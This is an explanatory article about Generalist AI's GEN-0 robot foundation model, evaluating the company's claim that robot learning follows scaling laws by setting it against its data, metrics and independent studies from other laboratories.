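# GEN-0 and Generalist AI's claim of scaling laws for robot learning

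## What GEN-0 is and what it was trained on

GEN-0 is an AI model for controlling robots, announced by the American startup Generalist AI on 4 November 2025. The company calls it an embodied foundation model, meaning a large neural network that learns from broad data about physical action before engineers adapt it to a particular robot and task. Robots running GEN-0 have folded cardboard boxes, packed phones into cases and serviced robot vacuum cleaners. A rival model, π0, folded the same boxes at about the same speed.

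Generalist reported that it had trained GEN-0 on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation (the handling of objects with hands or grippers), and that performance rose predictably with more data and larger networks. Developers of language models have used such regularities, called scaling laws, to plan their spending. A robotics company with a scaling law could estimate how many more hours of recordings it would need to reach a given level of performance, and forecasters could extrapolate the trend to predict progress in automating physical labour.

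### The company and its announcement

Pete Florence, Andy Zeng and Andrew Barry founded Generalist in 2024. According to 智东西's *Generalist AI融资超13亿，8VC领投* (2026), Florence, the chief executive, had worked at Google DeepMind on PaLM-E and RT-2, two early models that connected a language model to a robot's cameras and movements. Zeng, the chief scientist, also came from Google DeepMind. Barry, the chief technology officer, had spent five years as a robotics engineer at Boston Dynamics.

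The company had raised about $140 million before June 2026, according to Sacra's investment profile *Generalist*. That month it raised another $400 million at a valuation of $2 billion, including the new money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026). Radical Ventures led the round, and Nvidia and Bezos Expeditions took part. A securities filing that 智东西 reported in August showed a further $198 million, which brings the total to roughly $740 million. The valuation after that last round is less certain, because the $3 billion figure in TechCrunch's *Robotics startup Generalist reaches $3B valuation, sources say* comes from unnamed sources.

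Generalist announced GEN-0 in a blog post, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. It published no research paper alongside the post and did not release the data or the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so outsiders cannot rerun the experiments behind the graphs in the post. Generalist disclosed some basic facts about GEN-0 only months later, in the posts that introduced its successors, GEN-1 in April 2026 and GEN-1.5 in August.

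### Why robots had so little to learn from

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons and put online. Robot models lack a similarly "readily accessible source of quality data about how humans manipulate objects", according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). They need action trajectories, which are recorded sequences of movements together with what the cameras and sensors registered at each moment. An online video of someone folding a shirt shows the cloth and the hands, but it doesn't include measured hand positions, grip force or commands that a motor could carry out.

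The usual remedy has been teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely through the task while a computer records the data. Because the data comes from the robot's own joints and cameras, it fits the robot exactly, but gathering it is slow. Each hour of data requires at least an hour of a robot's and an operator's time, and someone has to bring the robot to the laundry or car parts it will handle.

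Generalist also objects to the quality of the resulting data. In an essay on what it calls physical commonsense, the company argued that delay, weak touch feedback and awkward controls make operators plan each finger movement deliberately, so the recorded movements are stiff and a model trained to imitate them is jerky and slow. Playing the recordings back faster does not fix this, because a dropped object still falls at the same speed. Generalist has an interest in this argument because its business is built on a different way of collecting data, but the point about falling objects is sound, and it also applies to anything that swings, slides or flops.

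### From recordings to a robot that folds shirts

Suppose the aim is a robot that folds T-shirts. In pretraining, the first and much larger stage, the model trains on recordings of many kinds of activities, few of which involve a T-shirt. At each moment, it predicts the next movement from the sensor data so far. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights slightly to bring the prediction closer to what the person did. After enough repetitions, the network learns patterns that many tasks share, such as how cloth gives when someone pulls it or when a grip is about to slip.

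Post-training then uses a much smaller set of recordings, this time of shirts, for the robot that will fold them. In its main robot tests of GEN-0, Generalist used from 5.6 hours to 550 hours or more of task-specific data.

To measure progress, the company relies mostly on next-action prediction error: how far the model's predicted movement lies from the recorded one, on data that it kept out of training. Generalist computes it as a squared distance,

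$$\text{error} = \lVert \mathbf{a}^{\star} - \hat{\mathbf{a}} \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{\star}$ is the movement in the recording and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ the model's prediction. If a person's gripper moved three centimetres towards the sleeve and the model predicted two, the model missed by one centimetre, and the squaring makes large misses count for much more than small ones. The measure needs no robot, only stored recordings, which makes it cheap to compute thousands of times. It also has an obvious blind spot. If the person in the recording began with the left sleeve and the model would have begun with the right, the error is large, although the shirt might end up folded just as well. The success rate, the share of attempts in which a robot acting on its own completes the task, has no such problem, but somebody has to set up a robot and count.

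### What the 270,000 hours are

In its 2025 announcement, Generalist used the name "robot data operations" for "1,000s of data collection devices and robots" at work in homes, warehouses and workplaces around the world. This description made it easy to conclude that robots had produced the 270,000 hours. The Data Points newsletter's summary of *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) encouraged the same conclusion by comparing the figure with "existing robotics datasets", as Generalist had done in its own chart.

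Five months later, *GEN-1: Scaling Embodied Foundation Models to Mastery* (2026) stated that Generalist had trained the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 "without any robot data", using recordings from cheap devices worn by people. This is compatible with the 2025 statement if the robots mentioned there supplied only post-training data, which is probably what happened. The headline 270,000 hours are therefore recordings of people at work, and comparing them with hours logged on robots mixes two kinds of data that differ in cost and in what a robot can learn from them.

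The devices are pincers that a person wears or holds, one for each hand. Ars Technica reported that they are called "data hands". Someone can peel potatoes with them more or less normally while the devices capture small movements and images. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes each human demonstration for the latest model as sensor data plus an action trajectory. The recordings are useful for robots because of the shape of the tool. A bare hand has five fingers and can do things that no ordinary gripper can copy, but whatever a person does with pincers, a robot with a similar gripper could in principle do too. No one has to label the movements, because the recording already shows what the model has to predict, which is where the pincers went next and how far they opened or closed.

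Generalist says that the devices let wearers feel the resistance of objects, and that after a few minutes people stop planning their movements and just react. It has recorded people knitting and painting miniatures this way, tasks that would be very frustrating to do by remote control. The recordings also include small slips and recoveries that a careful teleoperator would avoid.

Data recorded without a robot lacks some of the information a robot needs. The recording shows where the gripper should be, but a robot has to get it there with its own joints. An arm with six joints may have to swing its elbow through a shelf to reach a position that is comfortable for a human wrist, and some positions will be out of reach. Force is also a difficulty, because a person tenses or relaxes the whole arm while pushing a box along a table, whereas a motor responds with its own strength and lag. In its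 posts on the three models, Generalist doesn't list the sensors in the pincers or say whether they store grip force. A model with only this pretraining has no training data showing how a robot responds to its commands. Generalist acknowledges this for GEN-1, which has to adapt to a robot's body and to the task at the same time, using about an hour of robot data per task.

The 270,000 hours of recordings would take about 31 years to play end to end. In November 2025 the company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, the equivalent of 250 people recording for forty hours each. Its computers could process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training, which is about six weeks' worth of new recordings. At that rate, one pass over the whole collection would take about four and a half days. The number of passes used to train GEN-0 is unknown.

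Several outside firms gather recordings for Generalist, which sorts them by how much direction the people making them get. Class 1 covers specified tasks, Class 3 covers whatever people choose to do, and Class 2 lies in between. To find out which kind helps most, the company pretrained models on eight selections of data, post-trained each on ten sets of long tasks and compared the errors. On the tasks that demand dexterity, the errors for the best and worst selections differed by only about 5 per cent. Oddly, combining one supplier's Class 2 and Class 3 recordings gave a higher prediction error than either class alone on every group of tasks.

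The same combination did better than either class on another measure, reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the distribution of many predictions sampled from the model with the recorded movement. Generalist thinks models with high error and low divergence tend to retain several distinct ways of doing a task, such as the two orders of folding sleeves, and that this can help later training by trial and error. The company concludes from its experiments that quality and diversity matter more than volume. That may well be right, but the published comparison omits the size of each selection, so readers cannot use it to judge the effect of volume.

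### What is known about the model

Generalist's graphs compare versions of GEN-0 with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The company wrote in the announcement that it had since gone beyond 10 billion. It tested the models on arms with six and seven degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) and on semi-humanoid robots with sixteen or more.

The only design feature with a name is Harmonic Reasoning, which Generalist describes as training the model to think and act at the same time. A chatbot can take ten seconds to answer, but a robot has to react while things around it are moving, such as a plate slipping out of its gripper. In the simplest robot control loop, the robot takes a picture, computes a movement and carries it out. While computing, it must either stand still or continue a movement it chose from an older picture. GEN-0 instead handles sensing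 and acting as two streams of tokens, the small units of data that such networks process. The streams are asynchronous, so new sensor readings can come in while movements go out. Generalist gives no speed for GEN-0. GEN-1.5 produces trajectories at 100 steps per second, and at that rate a controller that took a fifth of a second to react would be twenty steps behind.

GEN-0 also departs from the most common design of recent years, the vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers build a VLA by adding an output for movements to a model pretrained on images and text. *G0.5* (2026), a paper on a newer robot model, describes the prevailing version as a pretrained vision-language model joined to a separately trained action module. Because of the pretraining on web data, such a robot can recognize a shirt before it has learned to handle one. Generalist's founders helped invent this approach,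 but in *Going Beyond World Models & VLAs* the company called vision-language training a "helpful crutch" for a field short of robotics data, and said that it had never described its own models as VLAs.

It is unclear how much of GEN-0's network began as an image-and-text model. The statement that about 99 per cent of the parameters were trained from scratch refers to GEN-1. The company wrote that GEN-0's architecture "builds on the strengths of vision and language models" and was built for training directly on physical interaction, which doesn't settle the question. The answer would affect how much of GEN-0's performance can be credited to the 270,000 hours of data, since a model that starts with knowledge from the web needs to learn less from data collected with the pincers.

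The announcement also omits the network's architecture, how the hours of recordings divide among activities, and how much computation the training used. The graph comparing model sizes shows computation only relative to the 7-billion-parameter version, which is set to 1.0. Another laboratory could not repeat the training from this description, even with the recordings.

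## The company's case that robot learning follows scaling laws

A scaling law describes how a model's error changes as one quantity grows and the rest of the recipe stays the same, so Generalist could make a case about scaling without describing much of its network. The pattern comes from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that error depended strongly on the size of the network, the amount of text and the amount of computation, and very little on the network's depth or width. The trends were smooth over several orders of magnitude, so a developer could train small models and extrapolate to estimate the error of a much larger one.

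In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, Generalist claims that robotics now has scaling laws too. The company varied network size and the amount of pretraining data, then tested whether physical robots also completed more tasks with more pretraining.

### Model size and ossification

Generalist kept one long task out of both pretraining and post-training, and tracked how well models with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters predicted the movements in it as pretraining went on. The 1-billion-parameter model levelled off early, even though it kept receiving more data. The two larger models kept improving, and the 7-billion-parameter model did best.

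The company compares this levelling-off to ossification, a term from *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021). The paper compared networks trained on English text and then Python code with networks of the same size trained only on Python. Pretraining on English helped a great deal when Python was scarce. But when there was plenty of Python, the smallest pretrained networks ended up worse than those trained only on Python, even with ten or a hundred times as much code as a network of that size could use. Pretraining had apparently left their weights in a state that later training couldn't shift them out of.

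Generalist's graph cannot show that pretraining did any harm, because it has no post-training stage and no comparison with a model trained from scratch. The small model may instead have reached its capacity. Kaplan and colleagues had found the same for language models. Returns diminish if the data grows while the network stays the same size, and the remedy is to enlarge both together (about five times the data for eight times the parameters). Under either explanation, a laboratory that trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 270,000 hours of recordings would waste much of them, and one with a large model but little data would not notice the problem. Generalist suggests that this is why earlier robotics researchers had not reported the effect, which seems plausible.

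The claim of a "phase transition" is harder to defend. The announcement's summary places the transition at 7 billion parameters, but the 6-billion model was already past it. A phase transition in physics is abrupt, as when water freezes, and three model sizes, with none between 1 and 6 billion parameters, are too few to tell an abrupt change from a gradual one. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes an outside test in which success rose from 61 to 75 to 79 per cent as the model grew from 2 to 5 to 10 billion parameters, which looks gradual.

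Generalist also concludes from the graph that physical skill has a higher "activation threshold" than abstract reasoning, so a laboratory has to train a large network before it sees much benefit. It notes that researchers had seen ossification in language models of around 10 million parameters, while in robotics it appears in a model a hundred times that size. The company connects this gap to Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that perception and dexterity, which people find effortless, take far more computation than abstract reasoning.

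This argument is weak, because the size at which a network saturates depends on how much data it gets, and the two experiments used very different kinds and amounts of data. Something similar happens to language models at the sizes in Generalist's graph. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model, taken after 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After both received the same further training to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version did over 2 per cent worse on several standard tests. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such loss at up to 3 trillion tokens. Unlike GEN-0's small version, the 1-billion-parameter model kept improving until the instruction training began, so the two effects are not identical. Still, the finding removes most of the hundredfold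 contrast on which the appeal to Moravec rests.

### More pretraining data, less error

Generalist tested whether the benefit of more pretraining data lasts through post-training, which matters more to robot buyers than pretraining error. It pretrained models on different-sized subsets of its data, then post-trained each model on 16 sets of tasks at once, using written instructions to specify the task. The sets ranged from building with Lego and packing fast food to open-ended tasks meant to test generalization. On all 16 sets, models pretrained on more data had lower next-action prediction error. This agreement is impressive, but it counts for less than 16 independent confirmations would, because the same pretrained models produced every result.

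The company describes the relationship with a power law, in the form that Kaplan and colleagues had used for text:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha_D}$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error on a given set of tasks once post-training has levelled off, and $D$ is the size of the pretraining dataset, which Generalist counts in action trajectories and not in hours. The exponent $\alpha_D$ determines how fast the error falls. The constant $D_c$ sets the overall level: it is the dataset size at which the formula would give an error of exactly 1. Kaplan and colleagues warned that their $D_c$ had no fundamental meaning because it depended on how they cut text into tokens, and the robotic version must likewise depend on how Generalist cuts recordings into trajectories and in what units it measures movement. Taking logarithms gives

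$$\log L = \alpha_D \log D_c - \alpha_D \log D ,$$

so on a graph with two logarithmic axes the law is a straight line that slopes down by $\alpha_D$.

Neither the text of the announcement nor the caption of the graph gives a value for $\alpha_D$ or $D_c$. This is a serious omission, because the exponent determines how much more data is needed to reduce the error. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by $2^{-\alpha_D}$, and halving the error takes $2^{1/\alpha_D}$ times as much data. The first two rows below use exponents assumed for illustration, and the third uses the exponent Kaplan and colleagues measured for language.

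| Exponent | Fall in error per doubling of data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (assumed) | about 7% | 1,024 times as much |
| 0.2 (assumed) | about 13% | 32 times as much |
| 0.095 (language) | about 6% | about 1,500 times as much |

Halving the error from a base of 270,000 hours would take about 8.6 million hours of recordings with an exponent of 0.2, and about 276 million with an exponent of 0.1, assuming trajectories keep the same average length. Generalist could conceivably collect the smaller amount. Either exponent would produce a straight line on the company's graph and count as "predictable" improvement.

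The formula also predicts that the error approaches zero as $D$ grows. This cannot be right for recordings of people, because they vary unpredictably in how they do a task, starting with the left sleeve one day and the right the next. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their own curves would have to flatten before reaching zero, and later studies of language models added a constant for the error that no amount of data removes, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts. For example, if the error were 0.003, of which 0.002 was unpredictable variation, and the exponent were 0.2, then 32 times as much data would halve only the remaining 0.001, reducing the total by a sixth.

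Leaving out the floor may do no harm within the range that Generalist measured, but it can make extrapolation unreliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model for this reason. Other curves can also fit a limited range. *EgoScale* (2026), a study of pretraining on first-person recordings of people, fitted one in which the error falls by a fixed amount with each doubling.

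Generalist offers the law as a planning tool and seems to want to extrapolate from it. Its example is clothes handling, which covers sorting, untangling, buttoning and hanging garments in a real workplace. The company says it can predict performance on this task given 1 billion action trajectories. How far that goes beyond its existing data depends on the length of a trajectory, which the announcement's text does not give. The 270,000 hours contain 972 million seconds. If each trajectory lasted one second, the company would already have almost a billion of them, but if each lasted ten seconds, the prediction would be for a dataset about ten times larger than the one it had.

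The company also wants to know how much less post-training data it would need if it pretrained on more data. Hernandez and colleagues had measured this relationship for text and code. In one of their examples, a network with 40 million parameters was pretrained on English and then trained on 300,000 characters of Python. Pretraining on English helped about as much as an additional 300 million characters of Python would have, or a thousand times the amount used. This multiple shrank as the amount of Python grew, so the proportional saving was largest when task data was scarcest. A similar result in robotics would be useful because collecting task data requires a robot, while people can collect pretraining data with the pincers alone.

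How well pretraining data can substitute for task data depends on how closely it resembles the task. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this resemblance using the "transfer gap" and found that it varied widely between datasets. When the gap is large, spending on data from the task itself is more effective. GEN-0 has to transfer what it learns from human arms to robot arms, and Generalist has published no estimate of that gap. Its tests on robots are the best available evidence that the gap is not too large.

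### Tests on physical robots

Low error on stored recordings does not guarantee that a robot will finish the job. Each moment in a recording follows from what the person did, but a robot has to continue from wherever its own last movement left things. A small mistake can therefore put it in a situation that none of the recordings contain.

Generalist ran blind A/B evaluations, in which evaluators compared models without knowing which one was controlling the robot. After only 5.6 hours of task-specific post-training, the models with more pretraining completed more tasks on average. The best results, which reached 99 per cent in some cases, came from combining the full pretraining collection with all of the more than 550 hours of task data. Different people collected the pretraining and post-training data in entirely different places, so the models could not have succeeded by remembering the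 test kitchen or workbench from pretraining.

This is the most persuasive part of the announcement because it connects error, which is easy to measure, to task success, which is what customers pay for. The power law predicts only error, though, and Generalist offers no formula for converting that into a success rate, such as the share of shirts folded. The 99 per cent figure is also a peak, from a setup with about a hundred times as much task data as the smaller one, and Generalist does not give the number of attempts in the text.

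Generalist gave more specific figures in April 2026, when it introduced GEN-1. It compared the November 2025 version of GEN-0 on three tasks with a copy trained on each task from scratch, without pretraining. GEN-1 reached 99 per cent on the same three tasks.

| Task | Success without pretraining | Success with GEN-0 |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% |
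| Packing phones | 42% | 62% |
| Mean of the three | 19% | 64% |

The averages of 19 and 64 per cent cover three tasks, which Generalist does not mention where it quotes them. The benefit varied greatly between tasks. Box folding went from almost always failing to succeeding four times out of five, while phone packing gained only 20 points. A different choice of three tasks could have changed the averages considerably.

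Even so, gains this large are good evidence that a robot can learn from recordings of people wearing pincers, because the pretraining collection contained no robot data. Some of the gains may come from training on images and text, if GEN-0 had any. The comparison also has only two points, no pretraining and all of it, so it can show that the data helps but not the shape of the curve in between. For that, the company's case still depends on the graphs from November 2025.

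### Eight datasets and the question of quality

After comparing eight pretraining datasets, Generalist ranked data quality and diversity above "sheer volume". That finding is awkward for its scaling law, in which volume is the only variable.

Partner B supplied two batches of Class 2 data (recordings made under partial direction), labelled "Skills" and "Objs", presumably because it had organized one around skills and the other around objects. Models pretrained on the skills batch had the lowest errors of the eight datasets on both dexterity and practical applications. Errors with the objects batch were about 4 per cent higher on both, which is nearly the full gap between the best and worst datasets. The instructions given to the people wearing the pincers therefore seem to matter, even when the supplier is the same. However, the table has only one number per dataset and task group, so it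 doesn't show how much the results would change if Generalist trained the same model again.

The differences are larger on reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, at 7 to 13 per cent between best and worst, depending on the group of tasks. This measure addresses a weakness of squared error, which *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) illustrates with a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. A model trained to minimize squared error will average the two and hit the obstacle. Reverse KL divergence heavily penalizes movements that the driver would almost never make but has no explicit penalty for leaving out one of the driver's options, so a model that always passes on the left does well.

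A recording contains only one movement for each moment, so Generalist has to approximate. It draws $M$ predictions $\hat{\mathbf{a}}_1, \dots, \hat{\mathbf{a}}_M$ from the model and places a bell curve of fixed width around each of them, and another around the recorded movement $\mathbf{a}^{\star}$. Written out, its estimate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{\mathbf{a}}_m-\mathbf{a}^{\star}\rVert^2+\log\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{\mathbf{a}}_m-\hat{\mathbf{a}}_k\rVert^2}\right].$$

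The first term grows as the predictions move away from the recording. The second is never positive, and it falls as the predictions spread apart. If a model sometimes predicts the left sleeve and sometimes the right, this variety therefore lowers the second term, whereas it would only raise squared error. A little random scatter has the same effect, so a low overall value does not prove that the model has learned two good ways to fold a shirt. Generalist reports that models with low values on both measures tend to do better after post-training on demonstrations.

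The finding about quality and the law about volume can both be true. The law describes what happens when a developer adds more data of a similar kind, and a different mixture could have its own $D_c$ and exponent. Generalist does not explain how it chose its subsets, but if it drew them at random, the larger ones would have contained more kinds of activity as well as more hours. Earlier robotics research suggests that this variety matters. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reported that adding new environments and objects helped far more than adding demonstrations in the old ones, and *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found a power law in the number of pretraining demonstrations, provided the tasks were diverse enough.

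The eight datasets nevertheless do not support a claim as strong as "more than sheer volume". Assuming a power-law exponent of 0.1, a developer could make up the 4.4 per cent gap on dexterity by collecting 57 per cent more data, or 25 per cent more with an exponent of 0.2. In both cases, doubling the data would help more than switching from the worst supplier's batch to the best. Generalist could separate the effect of volume from that of variety by pretraining on the same number of hours drawn from fewer activities, and on fewer hours drawn from the same activities, and comparing the errors.

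## Doubts about the claim and what independent studies found

Radical Ventures, which led Generalist's June 2026 funding round and stands to profit if others believe the scaling claim, accepted it in full, calling Generalist "the first company to demonstrate clear scaling laws in robotics". The press was more cautious. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter used the title *Training power laws translate to robotics*, but wrote in the item's headline that huge datasets "may establish" such laws. Ars Technica wrote that the company had "touted" GEN-0 as a proof of concept.

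Much of the praise from close followers of the field came later and was for GEN-1 and the wearable devices. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* praised the range of dexterous tasks and said that recording people doing chores could be the cheapest route to specialized robots, if it works. It expressed less confidence that the approach would carry over to long, messy tasks. It called folding 86 T-shirts in a row less impressive than a rival's robot folding assorted laundry in an unfamiliar home.

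Few named roboticists outside the company seem to have commented publicly on GEN-0. Radical Ventures wrote that researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and elsewhere had hailed GEN-1.5, a later model, as a "GPT-3 moment", but it named none of them. Laboratories that ran their own scaling experiments provided a more useful response.

### Undisclosed attempts

Generalist chose the tasks, ran the tests and published no paper. Blind comparisons stop an evaluator from favouring one model, but they don't control which tasks are compared. Generalist AI's *GEN-1* acknowledged that some of the tasks the company attempted fell short of 99 per cent success, but did not say how many. *TWIRL #2* asked whether the share of tasks that reached that level was 99, 50 or 20 per cent, a question that also applies to GEN-0.

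The choice of tasks matters more for the success rates than for the trend. Any laboratory can get a high success rate by picking an easy task. GEN-0 averaged 64 per cent on three tasks that GEN-1 later mastered, so they were probably easier than the typical task the company tried, and GEN-0's average across all tasks was probably lower. To produce a false trend, Generalist would have had to drop the tasks on which pretraining didn't help. The company wrote in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that the power law holds for all the tasks it has measured. This is its best reply, but without a list of those tasks, readers have to take it on trust.

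Robotics laboratories usually test their own models on tasks they choose themselves, but many disclose more than Generalist AI has. *EgoScale*, a paper by Nvidia researchers, reports the number of trials and a marking scheme for each task. For example, a robot earns a tenth of a point for picking up a syringe.

### Prediction error and working robots

Generalist's power law covers only error on stored recordings. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) measured how well such error predicts success on a real robot. A cheap robot arm had to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy (the model that turns camera images into movements) on 12 to 200 demonstrations and kept another 25 out of training. He then compared the errors of 82 trained models on those 25 with their success in 930 attempts on the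 real arm.

Within each kind of policy, models with lower error succeeded more often. But error fell regularly as demonstrations were added, and its correlation with success was no stronger than the number of demonstrations alone would produce. Among models trained on the same demonstrations, the correlation disappeared. Across kinds of policy at 200 demonstrations, the ranking by error was nearly the reverse of the ranking by success. The policy with the lowest error, a version of Diffusion Policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

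In 96 per cent of its attempts, this policy never moved the arm from its resting position. Testing on the held-out recordings could not reveal the problem, because the person giving the demonstration always moved. Staying still even scored well at the start of the recordings, where the person paused before moving. When Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, while the prediction error got slightly worse.

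Part of the reversal is an artefact, because Cowling scored each policy over the stretch of movement it plans at once. That stretch was 24 steps for Diffusion Policy and 100 for a policy called ACT, and errors grow the further ahead a model predicts. Only two of the policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, had stretches of equal length. With 200 demonstrations their errors were almost the same, yet SmolVLA succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts and π0.5 in 73 per cent. Nearly all of this difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA never started. Once the arm was moving, SmolVLA succeeded 71 per cent of the time and π0.5 73 per cent, and SmolVLA's error predicted its success well (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be perfect). The best reply to the study's gloomier findings is therefore that prediction error can measure how well a robot does a task, although it misses failures that never occur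 in the recordings.

The study is also small, with only one task and one robot arm, and its tests took place in dimmer light than the demonstrations. Judging by the length of the held-out recordings, 200 demonstrations last about an hour in total.

Generalist's scaling law describes how one design improves as its data grows, and in that kind of comparison Cowling also saw error and success improve together. His results cast more doubt on the ranking of the eight pretraining datasets, where the best and worst errors on dexterity differed by only about 5 per cent. When Cowling retrained ACT on the same demonstrations from a different random start, its error changed by 4 to 7 per cent. Four SmolVLA models with errors within about 1 per cent of each other got the arm moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts. Errors may vary less between runs with as much data as GEN-0 had, but Generalist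 published no repeat runs to show this.

The study supports one of Generalist's technical choices, which is to base its law on the error of the predicted movement. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by repairing deliberately corrupted movements, and their score on that task, measured on held-out demonstrations, became two to five times worse during training. Over the same period, the error of the movements they produced held steady or fell, by up to 29 per cent. The error of the predicted movement is the more informative of the two measures.

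*EgoScale* provides evidence at a much larger scale. Nvidia's researchers used their own model and data, though the company has invested in Generalist. The data was first-person video of people working, from which software estimated wrist and finger movements. The researchers pretrained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of this video, then post-trained each one for five tasks with a many-jointed robotic hand, such as separating one card from a deck or unscrewing a bottle cap. As the error on held-out video fell, the average completion score on the robot rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The score gives credit for partial progress, so 0.71 does not mean the robot finished 71 per cent of its attempts.

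Cowling's objection applies here too. If one quantity falls steadily as data grows and another rises steadily, the two will track each other whether or not either explains the other, and five dataset sizes are not enough to tell whether one does. This may matter little to a company deciding whether to buy more recordings, because more data brought both lower error and better performance in *EgoScale*, in Cowling's tests and in GEN-0's own robot trials. None of the three gives a formula for converting error into a success rate. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* had found that squared error often did not correlate with real-world performance, and used human scoring of the robots instead.

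### The data trend in other laboratories

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* is the closest to a repeat of GEN-0's experiment, because Xiaomi also pretrained on recordings from hand-held grippers. Its researchers pretrained copies of a 5-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, up to 20,000 hours, and gave them all the same post-training. Robots then used the models to store shoes, pack bags and tidy tables and sofas in rooms that were new to the models. Without pretraining on movements, the robots succeeded 26 per cent of the time. This rose to 53 per cent with 2,500 hours and to 75 per cent with 20,000. The first 2,500 hours added more than the next 17,500, and the last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added 6 percentage points.

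Even the version without movement data started from a model pretrained on images and text, so the gains must have come from the recorded movements. GEN-0's tests don't show whether its gains did too. But Xiaomi drew its post-training data from a collection that included more than 7,200 hours from its own robots, so its results provide little evidence of how well wearable data works when robot data is scarce.

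*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) also reports this trend. When AgiBot's researchers increased the training data from 300 to 30,000 hours, success across 100 real-robot tasks rose from 17.1 to 44.1 per cent. They did not adapt the model to any single task.

The benefit of more pretraining data depends on the test. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of first-person video, post-trained each model on 50 simulated tasks and tested it in simulation. In scenes that looked like the post-training demonstrations, success stayed between 87 and 89 per cent regardless of the amount of video, and a model without this pretraining reached 87.9 per cent. As the amount of video increased, success rose from 49.1 to 73.2 per cent in scenes with new backgrounds and table surfaces, and from 21.5 to 42.9 per cent when clutter, lighting and table height varied as well.

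The result was probably flat because there was little room for improvement. In a second configuration of the model, which started lower, success in familiar scenes rose from 71.2 per cent with 100 hours to 80 per cent with 10,000. GEN-0's tests could likewise make pretraining look less useful than it is if they took place where the post-training data was collected. Generalist collected its pretraining and post-training data in separate places, but the announcement doesn't say whether it tested the robots somewhere new.

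*Open-HumanWAM* also includes an experiment that helps assess Generalist's claim about diversity. Ma and colleagues built one series of datasets in which the number of tasks and scenes grew with the hours, and another in which even the 100-hour set covered all 2,288 tasks of the 5,000-hour one. Success rose faster with data in the first series. Both series end in the same 5,000-hour collection, so the steeper slope means that the narrow 100-hour set, with only 62 tasks, started from a lower success rate. On new backgrounds, the fitted slopes imply a gap of roughly 8 points. Variety and volume both helped, so when they grow together, a scaling curve that measures only volume includes some of the gain from variety.

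The kind of recording matters too. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by much of the same team, compared first-person video of people with teleoperated robot data. On tasks outside the post-training set, adding video kept lowering the error up to the limit of 5,000 hours, while adding robot data left it at about 0.025. The robot recordings came from a narrower range of places and activities, and the 100-hour robot set contained about 8,000 trajectories, compared with 45,000 in the human video set. This supports Generalist's decision to record people, although *HumanScale* used video with estimated hand positions and Generalist uses recordings from pincers.

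### Two curves that part ways

These studies agree on the direction of the trend but not on its shape, and the shape determines what a forecast looks like. Nvidia's researchers fitted a log-linear curve,

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D ,$$

in which each doubling of the data $D$ subtracts the same amount from the error $L$, about 0.002. In Generalist's power law, each doubling multiplies the error by the same factor, so the absolute gains shrink. The paper gives $D$ in hours, but the error would then turn negative at about 3,000 hours, well inside the range that Nvidia tested. The formula makes sense if $D$ counts thousands of hours.

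The table compares Nvidia's curve, read this way, with a power law that matches it at 1,000 and 20,000 hours and has an exponent of about 0.16.

| Hours of data | Error, log-linear | Error, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0240 | 0.0240 |
| 4,000 | 0.0198 | 0.0193 |
| 20,000 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 |
| 270,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0033 | 0.0081 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0 | 0.0068 |

Within the range that Nvidia measured, the power law and the log-linear curve differ by less than 3 per cent, a gap that a little noise could hide. At GEN-0's 270,000 hours, the power law predicts an error nearly 40 per cent higher than the log-linear curve does. At 3 million hours, the log-linear curve predicts zero error, which is impossible because the people recorded vary in how they work. Nvidia's researchers report an almost perfect fit but sensibly do not extrapolate from it.

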